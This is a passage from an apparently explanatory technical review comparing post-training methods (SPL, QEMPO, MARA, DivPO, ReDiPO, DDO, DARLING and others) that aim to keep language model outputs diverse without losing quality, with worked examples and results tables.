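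The example prompt asks for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Ordinary DPO often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. At a token temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words. SPL at a global temperature of 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

In mathematics, the benefit of SPL depended on problem difficulty and the number of attempts. The researchers trained another Mistral-7B model and drew 128 solutions per problem. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL at a global temperature of 1.1 produced at least one correct solution for 58.3% of problems, compared with 48.8% for DPO, or 54.1% for DPO with a token temperature of 1.1. But with a single attempt on easy GSM8K problems, DPO solved 34.2% and SPL only 24.3%. DPO also did better on medium-difficulty problems, even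 with 128 attempts.

The best setting was hard to predict. Raising the global temperature from 1.1 to 1.2 cut SPL's score on hard GSM8K problems to 43.1%, below ordinary DPO's score. On the hard part of MATH, a more difficult problem set, the same change raised SPL's score from 29.2% to 31.9%. Min-p sampling removed some of SPL's advantage, with DPO doing best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems.

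SPL also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been after SFT. SPL with a higher global temperature produced a better-calibrated model than SFT did, with accuracy similar to DPO's. Multiple-choice answers are a single token, so these tests provide little evidence about calibration on long answers.

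Quality fell at high values of α, and Slocum and colleagues found SPL worked best between α = β and the proportional setting, α = 1. They suggest that noisy ratings are one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the chat training data, and much of this was probably random error. If a fifth of raters choose a worse answer by mistake, a policy that matches the raters' proportions will give that answer a fifth of the time, while a policy that exaggerates the majority will almost never give it.

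The formula suggests another reason. The reference model helps separate fluent text from nonsense, and raising α reduces its influence. At a global temperature of 10, if the reference model assigns one text a probability ten billion times lower than another's, that gap shrinks to a factor of ten.

### The most entropy for a given quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from a required level of quality. Their method, QEMPO, looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average reward at least equals that of the ordinary RLHF policy. Since the RLHF policy itself meets this condition, the solution cannot have lower entropy. It has the form

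π(y) = exp(λ × r(y)) / Z

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the condition. The reference model has disappeared, which saves memory during training but leaves the reward model as the only guard against bad text. In the experiments, Pan and colleagues fix λ in advance instead of solving for the value that meets the condition, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the reference model. Its optimum and its loss for preference pairs have the same form as SPL's, though Pan and colleagues present it as a distinct method. Their main setting corresponds to SPL with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, which gives a global temperature of 1.4. Plain QEMPO corresponds to SPL with β = 0.

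They trained four instruction-tuned models on preference pairs, and the table shows results for the two larger ones. Diversity is the average of lexical, semantic and syntactic scores, and quality is GPT-4o's rating of answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B diversity | Qwen2.5-7B quality | Llama-3.1-8B diversity | Llama-3.1-8B quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.33 | 7.78 | 39.51 | 7.67 |
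| RLHF | 36.95 | 7.90 | 38.03 | 7.80 |
| SPL | 40.75 | 7.82 | 37.19 | 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 38.72 | 7.92 | 39.24 | 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 38.34 | 7.96 | 39.74 | 7.31 |

SPL gave the Qwen model the most diversity with a small loss in quality, but made the Llama model worse on both measures. Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to SPL's separate weights for entropy and the reference model. This is doubtful, because QEMPO-KL separates them in the same way. The difference more likely comes from the chosen weights or other training settings. Each method was tested at only one setting, so the results cannot show which has the better quality-diversity curve.

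QEMPO scored higher than RLHF on both diversity and quality for all four models. The diversity gains were 1.2 to 2.5 points. The quality gains were clear for the two small models, but the gains of 0.02 and 0.04 points for the two larger ones are too small to mean much.

When Pan and colleagues rewarded entropy in reinforcement learning on mathematics, entropy rose sharply and the reward collapsed. Wrong answers earned no reward, but the policy could still improve its objective on them by becoming more random. They fixed this by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. The resulting models performed about as well as RLHF models with one attempt and better with many, especially on harder problems.

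### Reversing the KL divergence

Other researchers keep a single penalty but change how it measures distance. The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's answers, whereas forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's.

If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the policy drops one completely, the reverse KL is log 2 (about 0.69), a modest penalty that a higher reward can outweigh, while the forward KL is infinite. Researchers therefore often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", and expect forward KL to preserve diversity.

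Reverse KL and forward KL are both f-divergences, which have the form Σ π_ref(y) × f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL uses f(u) = u × log u, and forward KL uses f(u) = −log u. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also an f-divergence, and it is symmetric in the two models.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to many f-divergences. For these, the reward equals β × f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. The new loss replaces DPO's β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) with this expression.

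They tested it by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences. Reverse KL gave an accuracy of 67.2% on the preference data and a distinct two-word score of 0.151. Forward KL raised the distinct score to 0.210, but accuracy fell to 54.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Jensen-Shannon divergence scored close to reverse KL, at 66.8% and 0.159. Much of the diversity from forward KL may therefore come from the model having learned little from the preferences.

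GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL penalty matters less than whether the objective's optimum has two peaks, because a language model is flexible enough to represent both. They consider the common intuition about the two directions misleading here because it comes from fitting a simple shape, such as one bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. In that case, reverse KL settles on one peak, while forward KL stretches the curve across both.

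With a forward KL penalty, the optimum differs from the familiar exponential formula. Dropping the parts that do not depend on the policy leaves

Σ π(y) × R(y) + β × Σ π_ref(y) × log π(y)

to maximize, where R(y) is the reward. Setting the derivative equal to a constant Λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives R(y) + β × π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and so

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is larger than any reward. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the best answer takes nearly everything. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and β is 0.001. Forward KL then gives the better answer 99.5% of the time. This is far milder than the ratio of more than 10^43 to 1 under reverse KL, but a user would still almost never see the other answer.

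Neither direction of KL evens out the probabilities of good answers that earn equal rewards. Suppose the reference model gives correct solution A nine times as often as correct solution B, and both have a reward of 1. Under the ordinary formula, reverse KL keeps the ratio at 9 to 1 whatever the value of β. Forward KL also keeps it, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, β/(Λ − 1). SPL raises the reference probabilities to the power β/α, so when α is twice β, the ratio falls to 3 to 1.

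*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) defends part of the older view. As the penalty weight β shrinks, the reward dominates the updates under reverse KL, and training increasingly pushes the model toward the highest reward, even if the optimum is diverse. This is compatible with the analysis of the optimum because training may never reach it.

### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. Take a good answer z that the reference model finds likely, and another good answer y. Under reverse KL they have equal probability when

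log π_ref(y) + R′(y)/β = log π_ref(z) + R(z)/β

where R′(y) is the corrected reward. Solving for it gives

R′(y) = R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

GX-Chen and colleagues call this Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch of sampled answers, MARA finds those whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. It then corrects the rewards of the answers that reached the threshold and leaves the others unchanged. The KL penalty already uses the reference probabilities, so the correction adds almost no computation.

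In the 9 to 1 example with β = 0.1, solution A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. Solution B gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22. At the optimum, that bonus multiplies B's probability relative to A's by nine, so the two become equally likely. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0022 has the same effect. SPL and QEMPO raise the relative probability of rare answers whether they are good or bad, whereas MARA does so only for answers above the threshold.

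MARA needs a reliable threshold. If the reward model overrates a strange answer enough to pass it, MARA adds a bonus because the reference model assigns that answer a low probability. MARA also makes good texts equally likely, which doesn't make the ideas behind them equally likely. If there are a hundred good ways to write a river metaphor and ten good ways to write one about a thief, the optimal model still produces river metaphors ten times as often.

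GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both numbers equally if the format was right. With ordinary training, all but one of the successful runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model already gave more often before training. With MARA, many runs ended up giving both numbers about equally often, still in the right format.

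The chat results were less decisive. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 10,000 real user requests, with the top-scoring share of each batch treated as good, and tested on NoveltyBench's curated prompts. Out of ten replies, the starting model averaged 4.01 distinct ones, GRPO 3.96, MARA with reverse KL 4.14, and MARA with forward KL 4.62. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the forward version shows a noticeable gain. Both MARA versions also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training.

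However, embedding distance did not recover. It was 0.220 for the starting model, 0.193 for GRPO, and 0.186 and 0.193 for the two versions of MARA. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows how to limit further loss, not how to recover a base model's variety.

In a drug design test, each method could score 10,000 candidate molecules. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. MARA's molecules were no more varied in structure. This fits its correction, which equalizes individual outputs regardless of how similar they are.

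*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction called inverse probability scaling. It divides the reward for each outcome, such as a final answer, by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. If a policy gives correct answer A 90% of the time and correct answer B 10% of the time, ordinary training reinforces A nine times as often. Dividing by these probabilities changes A's reward to 1/0.9 and B's to 1/0.1, so both answers receive the same total reinforcement.

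The software has to treat the divisor as a constant when it computes an update, because otherwise the divisor would cancel the policy's probabilities and leave nothing to learn. The method pushes the policy towards producing each outcome in proportion to its reward, so an outcome with half the reward of another appears half as often. A KL penalty then only blends this distribution with the reference model's. In reasoning and molecule design tasks, a version of GRPO with this correction collapsed less than the original and performed at least as well.

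Training a policy to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward suits tasks where a wrong answer gets zero. If a mediocre essay gets 0.5 and an excellent one gets 1.0, the policy would write mediocre essays a third of the time. Open-ended text also needs a rule for deciding which answers count as the same outcome.

### Forward KL in reasoning tasks

According to RLHF Book, many reasoning recipes omit the KL penalty. MARA has no effect in these recipes because its bonus shrinks to zero along with β. Several groups have instead brought back a penalty in a different form, to stop reasoning models from losing solutions they could once find.

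*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-RL, a method that uses forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence as a form of rehearsal. Before training, the original model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into a "mastered" set, along with its correct solutions. During training, the model learns from rewards alone on the remaining problems, while the divergence keeps it close to the stored solutions on the mastered ones. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the original model's correct solutions.

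The reward and the penalty act on different problems, so the objection that a forward KL penalty can have a collapsed optimum does not apply directly. The method can preserve variety that the original model had, but it does not make rare correct solutions more common. It also takes little extra compute, because the reference model does not need to run during training.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. The table gives pass@16 on Bird, the set used for training, and Spider, a different set of queries. The last column averages multi-attempt scores on six mathematics tests.

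| Training | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL with forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward and reverse KL performed equally well on Bird. DPH-RL did better on tasks outside the training data, where it kept abilities that the other methods lost. This advantage may come as much from rehearsing stored correct solutions as from the direction of the KL, because a reverse KL penalty uses only the policy's current answers.

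More rehearsal preserved more variety but lowered single-attempt accuracy. When Li and colleagues used every problem for both learning and rehearsal with the Jensen-Shannon version, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 62.8% in their main setting to 57.4%, below GRPO's 58.5%.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) tries to approximate forward KL training, which would require sampling from the ideal distribution of answers, something nobody can do directly. Its method, DMPO, samples a group of answers as GRPO does, builds a target distribution over that group, and trains the policy to match it. This keeps several successful solutions likely instead of reinforcing whichever appeared first, but the target can't include solutions missing from the group.

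Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL have produced conflicting results. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that reverse KL confines a model to reasoning that its reference model already produces, and combines forward KL with a reference model reweighted by reward. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high.

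These experiments tested different penalties. The low-probability study measured distance from a rough target derived from the current policy, not from a fixed reference model. Reverse KL forced the policy to match that imperfect target closely, while forward KL only discouraged it from dropping plausible tokens. In the Future-KL study, the penalty also helped determine which tokens received credit for a correct answer, so its direction affected more than diversity.

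## Choosing rarer good answers as training examples

Developers usually build DPO pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer in a sample as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. If the highest-scoring metaphor for time is nearly always a river, almost every pair teaches the model to write about rivers. In Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), Lanchantin and colleagues keep the DPO loss but choose an answer that is good and rare and reject one that is bad and common.

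### How DivPO builds a pair

For each training prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. A threshold, ρ, defines two sets. If the scores span R points, the high-reward set contains every answer within ρ × R points of the top score, and the low-reward set contains every answer within ρ × R points of the bottom score. The rarest answer in the high-reward set becomes the chosen one, and the most common answer in the low-reward set becomes the rejected one. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss.

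Suppose a model writes these six metaphors (the scores and probabilities are made up).

| Answer | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river that never turns back | 10 | 20% |
| Time is a thief in soft shoes | 9 | 4% |
| Time is a tailor letting out last year's coat | 8 | 0.5% |
| Time is a spoon with opinions | 6.5 | 0.01% |
| Time is like a river, I guess | 4 | 10% |
| Time soup clock the | 2 | 0.001% |

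The scores span 8 points, so at ρ = 0.25 each set covers 2 points. The river, the thief and the tailor form the high-reward set, and the last two answers form the low-reward set. DivPO chooses the tailor and rejects "Time is like a river, I guess". Ordinary DPO would choose the first river and reject the scrambled words. DivPO would do the same at ρ = 0.1, because each set would then contain only one answer. At ρ = 0.5 the high-reward set also includes the spoon, and DivPO chooses it over three better metaphors because it is the rarest.

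The example measures rarity by the probability the model assigns to each answer, which requires no comparison with the rest of the pool. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried measuring it by word frequency, which favours answers whose words seldom occur in the other answers, and by having a large language model read the whole set and pick the most and least unusual answers.

The scrambled words are the worst answer, but at ρ = 0.25 or 0.5 DivPO doesn't train against them because the other answer in the low-reward set is more common. This omission can matter in practice, and in their persona experiment Lanchantin and colleagues added ordinary pairs of valid and invalid answers to keep quality from falling.

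### Random personas

In that experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON. They generated 10,000 personas with each trained model. For each attribute, they divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers, then averaged the results. Every valid answer earned the same reward, so DivPO chose a rare valid answer and rejected a common one. In the online versions, the model kept producing new training answers as it learned.

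| Training | Different values | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Lanchantin and colleagues report a 45.6% improvement over online DPO, but this is the percentage-point difference between 54.1% and 8.5%, a more than sixfold relative increase. The most common names also became much more evenly spread than in the starting model, which had favoured Astrid. GPT-4o, tested for comparison, gave only about 38 different occupations in 10,000 personas.

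The percentages understate the gain over the starting model because that model gave valid answers less than half the time. It produced about 1,100 different values per attribute (24.1%), while online DivPO produced about 5,400 (54.1%).

Scores from ArmoRM, a general reward model, hardly changed. But little can go wrong with a random persona except its format, so this task is a weak test of quality. Training and testing also used the same single prompt, so the experiment could not show whether the variety carries over to other requests.

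### Stories and general requests

In a second experiment, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues trained it on 5,000 titles, with a pool of 100 answers for each, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the results of using the model's probability for an answer to measure its rarity. Different words are counted across 16 answers per title, and the last column shows how often ArmoRM scored an answer above the starting model's.

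| Training | Different words | Mean score | Wins over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.118 | n/a |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 44.4 | 0.165 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7% |

The DivPO paper's summary reports 74.6% more diversity than DPO with similar win rates, but the diversity figure comes from ρ = 0.3, where DivPO's win rate is 16 points lower than DPO's. At ρ = 0.1, where the win rates are similar, the gain in different words is only 10%. Still, DivPO at ρ = 0.3 beat the starting model on both diversity and quality. Raising the temperature or changing β in DPO never gave more diversity at the same quality.

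The researchers then had the original Llama model write a paragraph-long story from each word list. The stories from DivPO's lists had more varied wording, with a slight drop in quality at higher values of ρ. Because the model writing the stories had no DivPO training, the experiment tests the effect of varied word lists, not of training a model to write varied stories.

The strongest evidence for DivPO comes from general requests. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on 10,000 real user prompts and compared them on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges each model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 23.6% to 41.3% but reduced the number of distinct words from 1,393 to 995. With ρ = 0.4, DivPO reached 42.3% and 1,455 distinct words. The two methods' win rates are within the margin of error, so DivPO matched DPO's quality without its loss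 of diversity. DivPO's answers were 12% longer than DPO's at this setting, which accounts for some of the extra words. But at ρ = 0.2, its answers were shorter than DPO's and still had 18% more distinct words.

### Weighting the pairs

DivPO discards most of its pool. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep the usual pairs but give more weight to those with an unusual chosen answer. They measure an answer's deviation, δ, as its average distance from all the other answers to the same prompt. The distance is between the texts' embeddings, according to The Decoder's *midjourney develops new method to improve llms creative writing range*. Each prompt needs at least three answers, because two answers would always have the same deviation.

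Diversified DPO multiplies each pair's loss by the deviation of its chosen answer. Suppose raters compare answers A and B 100 times and prefer A 80 times. Ordinary DPO fits a reward gap of log(80/20), or log 4. If A has a deviation of 0.2 and B has one of 0.6, A's weighted wins are 16 and B's are 12, so the gap shrinks to log(16/12). With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal odds of A over B fall from about a million to one to about 18 to one. The weighting is equivalent to adding the log of each answer's deviation to its reward.

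This calculation requires each answer to win sometimes. If A always beats B, the weight changes how strongly the pair influences training but never makes the loss favour B. Chung and colleagues trained on stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, using readers' votes to measure quality. Comparing two stories' vote totals normally gives a single winner, so the weights probably worked mainly by focusing the limited training on unusual stories.

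They applied the same weights to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a base model directly and needs no reference model. Its loss combines supervised training on the chosen answer with a term that raises the odds of that answer, p/(1 − p), relative to the odds of the rejected one. The diversified version multiplies both terms by δ.

Chung and colleagues' best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with diversified DPO, wrote stories about as varied as human-written ones. The stories were similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the best instruction-tuned models they examined. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but they corrected this by adjusting the loss or using only high-quality stories. With enough stories per prompt, their method matched DivPO in quality.

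Creative Preference Optimization extends this approach beyond deviation. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes it as rewarding novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Rewarding novelty and surprise does not guarantee variety, because both are properties of single answers, and a model that always gives the same surprising answer could score well on both.

### A later test of both methods

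In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) compared their method, ReDiPO, with DivPO and diversified DPO. They argue that choosing rare answers from those an aligned model generates helps little if the model has almost stopped producing alternatives. When they asked Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground, it described a translucent child spirit every time.

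ReDiPO therefore adds answers from the base model. The base and aligned models each write 16 answers per prompt, and the aligned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their subject. Filters remove unsafe and low-scoring answers. ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar reward scores and chooses the one less similar to its nearest neighbour in the pool. Because both answers are about equally good, the model mainly learns variety from the pair, whereas it also learns quality from a DivPO pair.

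The table shows the average number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench's curated prompts.

| Model | Base | Aligned | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

DivPO did not increase the number of distinct answers for any of the three models. This does not flatly contradict the original results, because on Llama DivPO avoided most of the loss that DPO caused, much as it had on AlpacaEval, and the original paper measured variety in wording, not the number of distinct answers. Samuel and colleagues also wrote their own version of DivPO, trained each model only once, and were promoting a rival method, so their results don't settle how well a carefully tuned DivPO would do.

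ReDiPO's gains depended mostly on how it chose pairs. When the researchers paired OLMo's filtered answers at random, the score was only 5.76. When they skipped rewriting the base model's answers, it was 6.64. Rewriting sometimes changed the content. One of the researchers checked 30 examples per model and found that the topic was at least partly preserved in 93% of OLMo's examples but only 70% of Qwen's.

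ReDiPO had little effect on most tests of quality, though Llama's accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. The models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests, but the differences were within the margin of error.

When Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from the Reddit story data, Diversified DPO produced more distinct answers than ReDiPO (6.83 against 5.88). However, its IFEval accuracy was 56.6%, while ReDiPO and the original model both scored 81.7%. It also complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for ReDiPO and 4.2% for the original model. The weighting may not have caused these losses, because Diversified DPO learned from stories written by people while ReDiPO learned from filtered model answers, and the researchers did not test ordinary DPO on the same stories.

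### Target odds for an agent's options

DivPO sets no target for how common a rare answer should become, because its loss keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) set such a target in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*. They train agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions, and aim to keep several successful ways of completing it. An agent that has learned only one way to buy a laptop charger has no fallback if a page on that route is blocked.

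Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) first collects alternatives. The software takes a successful run, returns to a decision in the middle, and asks a larger expert model for different actions. The expert then completes the task after each action, which shows whether that choice can lead to success. For the successful actions at one decision, DDO sets target probabilities

q(j) = q_ref(j)^α / Σ q_ref(h)^α

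where q_ref(j) is the reference model's probability for action j, rescaled so that the successful actions sum to one. At α = 1 the target keeps the reference model's proportions, and at α = 0 it makes all successful actions equally likely. The main experiments use α = 0.5. If the reference model takes one successful action nine times as often as another, the target odds are then 3 to 1. SPL can give the same odds, but DDO flattens only those among successful actions.

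For two successful actions u and v, training compares the change in their odds that the target requires with the change the policy has made. The required change is

m* = log(q(u)/q(v)) − log(q_ref(u)/q_ref(v))

In the example, m* is log 3 − log 9, or −log 3. The loss is lowest when the policy has cut the common action's advantage by a factor of three, and it rises if the policy goes further. When one action succeeded and the other failed, DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss.

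Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of grid-based games and a simulated online shop. The table shows results averaged across all three. Coverage is the number of different successful strategies divided by the total number of attempts. The reference model had already been trained on successful runs. The DivPO row uses the probability measure.

| Training | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
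| Reference model | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO | 69% | 0.33 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

Coverage rises when a model succeeds more often, even if its successes are no more varied. Dividing coverage by the success rate gives roughly 0.53 strategies per success for DDO, 0.55 for the reference model and 0.46 for DPO. DDO thus seems to have made the agent more successful without narrowing its strategies as DPO did, but it doesn't seem to have made the agent's successes more varied than before.

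The preserved alternatives helped somewhat with recovery. When the researchers replaced one action in a successful run on the first set of games, DDO recovered 75.2% of the time and DPO 69.7%. On the same games, making all successful actions equally likely (α = 0) gave lower success and coverage than α = 0.5. Adding the expert's data improved both measures for DDO.

DDO requires an environment that can return to an earlier state so that the agent can try another action. This is easy in a game but often impossible once an agent has sent an email or spent money. DDO also requires a clear test of success, which a story does not have.

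### When a rare answer is merely odd

Without such a test, these methods rely on rarity and a reward model, and both can mislead. A clumsy rewording of the river metaphor may have a very low probability even though its idea is the most common one. Each extra token also lowers an answer's total probability, so an answer can count as rare just because it is long. This may explain why DivPO's AlpacaEval answers nearly doubled in length when ρ rose from 0.4 to 0.5, while the win rate fell from 42.3% to 31.3%.

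Averaging the log probability over the tokens, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for personas, reduces the bias towards long answers. Other diversity measures favour short answers. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) addresses this by balancing length as well as quality and diversity when selecting pairs. Training on only 3,000 of these pairs made the outputs of Llama and Olmo 2 models more varied in wording and meaning, with little loss of quality.

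Another weakness of DivPO's threshold is that it is relative to each pool. If ten answers all score between 8.0 and 8.4, DivPO still divides them into better and worse sets, so a small reward-model error can cause a good answer to be rejected. If every answer is poor, the least poor still form the high-reward set. Choosing the rarest answer in that set also favours unusual text, which a reward model trained mostly on ordinary answers may score inaccurately.

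Counting different words can also miss repetition in a story's structure. Lanchantin and colleagues print four stories made from DivPO's word lists for the title "The City of Lost Sounds". Two of them open with "In the City of Lost Sounds, the air was alive with". *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) finds more generally that models' stories converge on similar emotional arcs and types of opening, even after training designed to preserve diversity.

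DivPO also works only for training on preference pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues call this its main limitation, because developers cannot use DivPO with GRPO.

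## Rewarding answers that differ from one another

GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so software can compare them and give higher rewards to the ones that differ from the rest. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING).

### How DARLING scores a group

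For each training prompt, the model writes eight answers. A trained classifier like NoveltyBench's determines whether two answers mean the same thing, and matching answers form a cluster. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that fall outside its cluster. A reward model scores the answer's quality, and the training reward is quality times diversity.

The table shows an example with a smaller group of four answers and made-up quality scores. Each river answer differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The last two columns give the reward minus the group's average, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers an answer's probability.

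| Metaphor for time | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Push, quality alone | Push, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.175 | +0.025 |
| River, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.175 | +0.025 |
| Thief | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.075 | +0.225 |
| Spoon | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.425 | −0.275 |

When only quality is rewarded, the river metaphors gain the most probability. DARLING reinforces the thief metaphor nine times as strongly as either river metaphor. The spoon metaphor is just as distinctive as the thief, but it still loses probability because its quality is poor.

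The reward for an idea falls as the idea becomes more common, so training no longer pushes the best idea's share to 100%. Suppose a model has only two ideas, rivers, rated 0.9, and thieves, rated 0.8. If it writes about rivers with probability p, a river answer receives an average reward of 0.9 × (1 − p) and a thief answer receives 0.8 × p. Training settles where these are equal, at p = 0.53, if the classifier is perfect and the KL penalty is negligible. With ratings of 1.0 and 0.5, the weaker idea would still appear a third of the time. But if the model had ten ideas rated 1.0, each would receive 0.9 at a 10% share, and an idea rated 0.5 would disappear.

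Li and colleagues multiply the quality and diversity scores because their scales differ. A reward model's scores may span many points while diversity never exceeds 1, so one could dominate a plain sum, and a weighted sum needs tuning. Multiplication requires positive quality scores, because negative ones would make it reward repetition. With a quality of −3, an answer that matches another in a group of four would get −2, while a distinct answer would get −3.

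They also change GRPO to average the loss over all the tokens in the group, because averaging within each answer first favours long answers. And they stop dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division scales the reward differences in every group to the same size, so when eight answers are about equally good, it magnifies the reward model's noise.

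### Rewarding unlikely answers

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) describes a simpler approach that needs no classifier. The researchers trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. Ordinary GRPO helped when the model had up to 16 attempts at a theorem, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original. They traced this to what they call rank bias, in which training raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely but almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

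Their method, GRPO-Unlikeliness, ranks the G answers in a group by their current probability, starting from 0 for the likeliest, and sets

reward = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

where R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of 32, the likeliest answer earns 0.75 if correct and the least likely earns 0.99. Wrong proofs earn nothing however unusual they are.

During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 and GRPO-Unlikeliness solved 8,023. The GRPO-Unlikeliness run also used a KL penalty five times as heavy. In a separate run, the heavier penalty alone prevented the decline in performance with many attempts but improved little on the original model. With one or two attempts, GRPO-Unlikeliness did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO.

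In open-ended writing, this method has the same weakness as DivPO's probability measure, because an odd rewording can count as rare.

### The comparison on Llama models

Li and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. In the table, the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard columns give the percentage of wins against fixed reference answers, and the ArenaHard column covers only creative writing. The EQ-Bench column gives a rating for creative writing, and the last column gives NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers out of ten.

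| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, starting model | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 639 | 4.34 |
| 8B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 59.5 | 724 | 3.53 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, starting model | 44.6 | 17.7 | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 1261 | 2.31 |
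| 70B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5 | 84.2 | 1346 | 3.15 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4 | 91.2 | 1531 | 4.26 |

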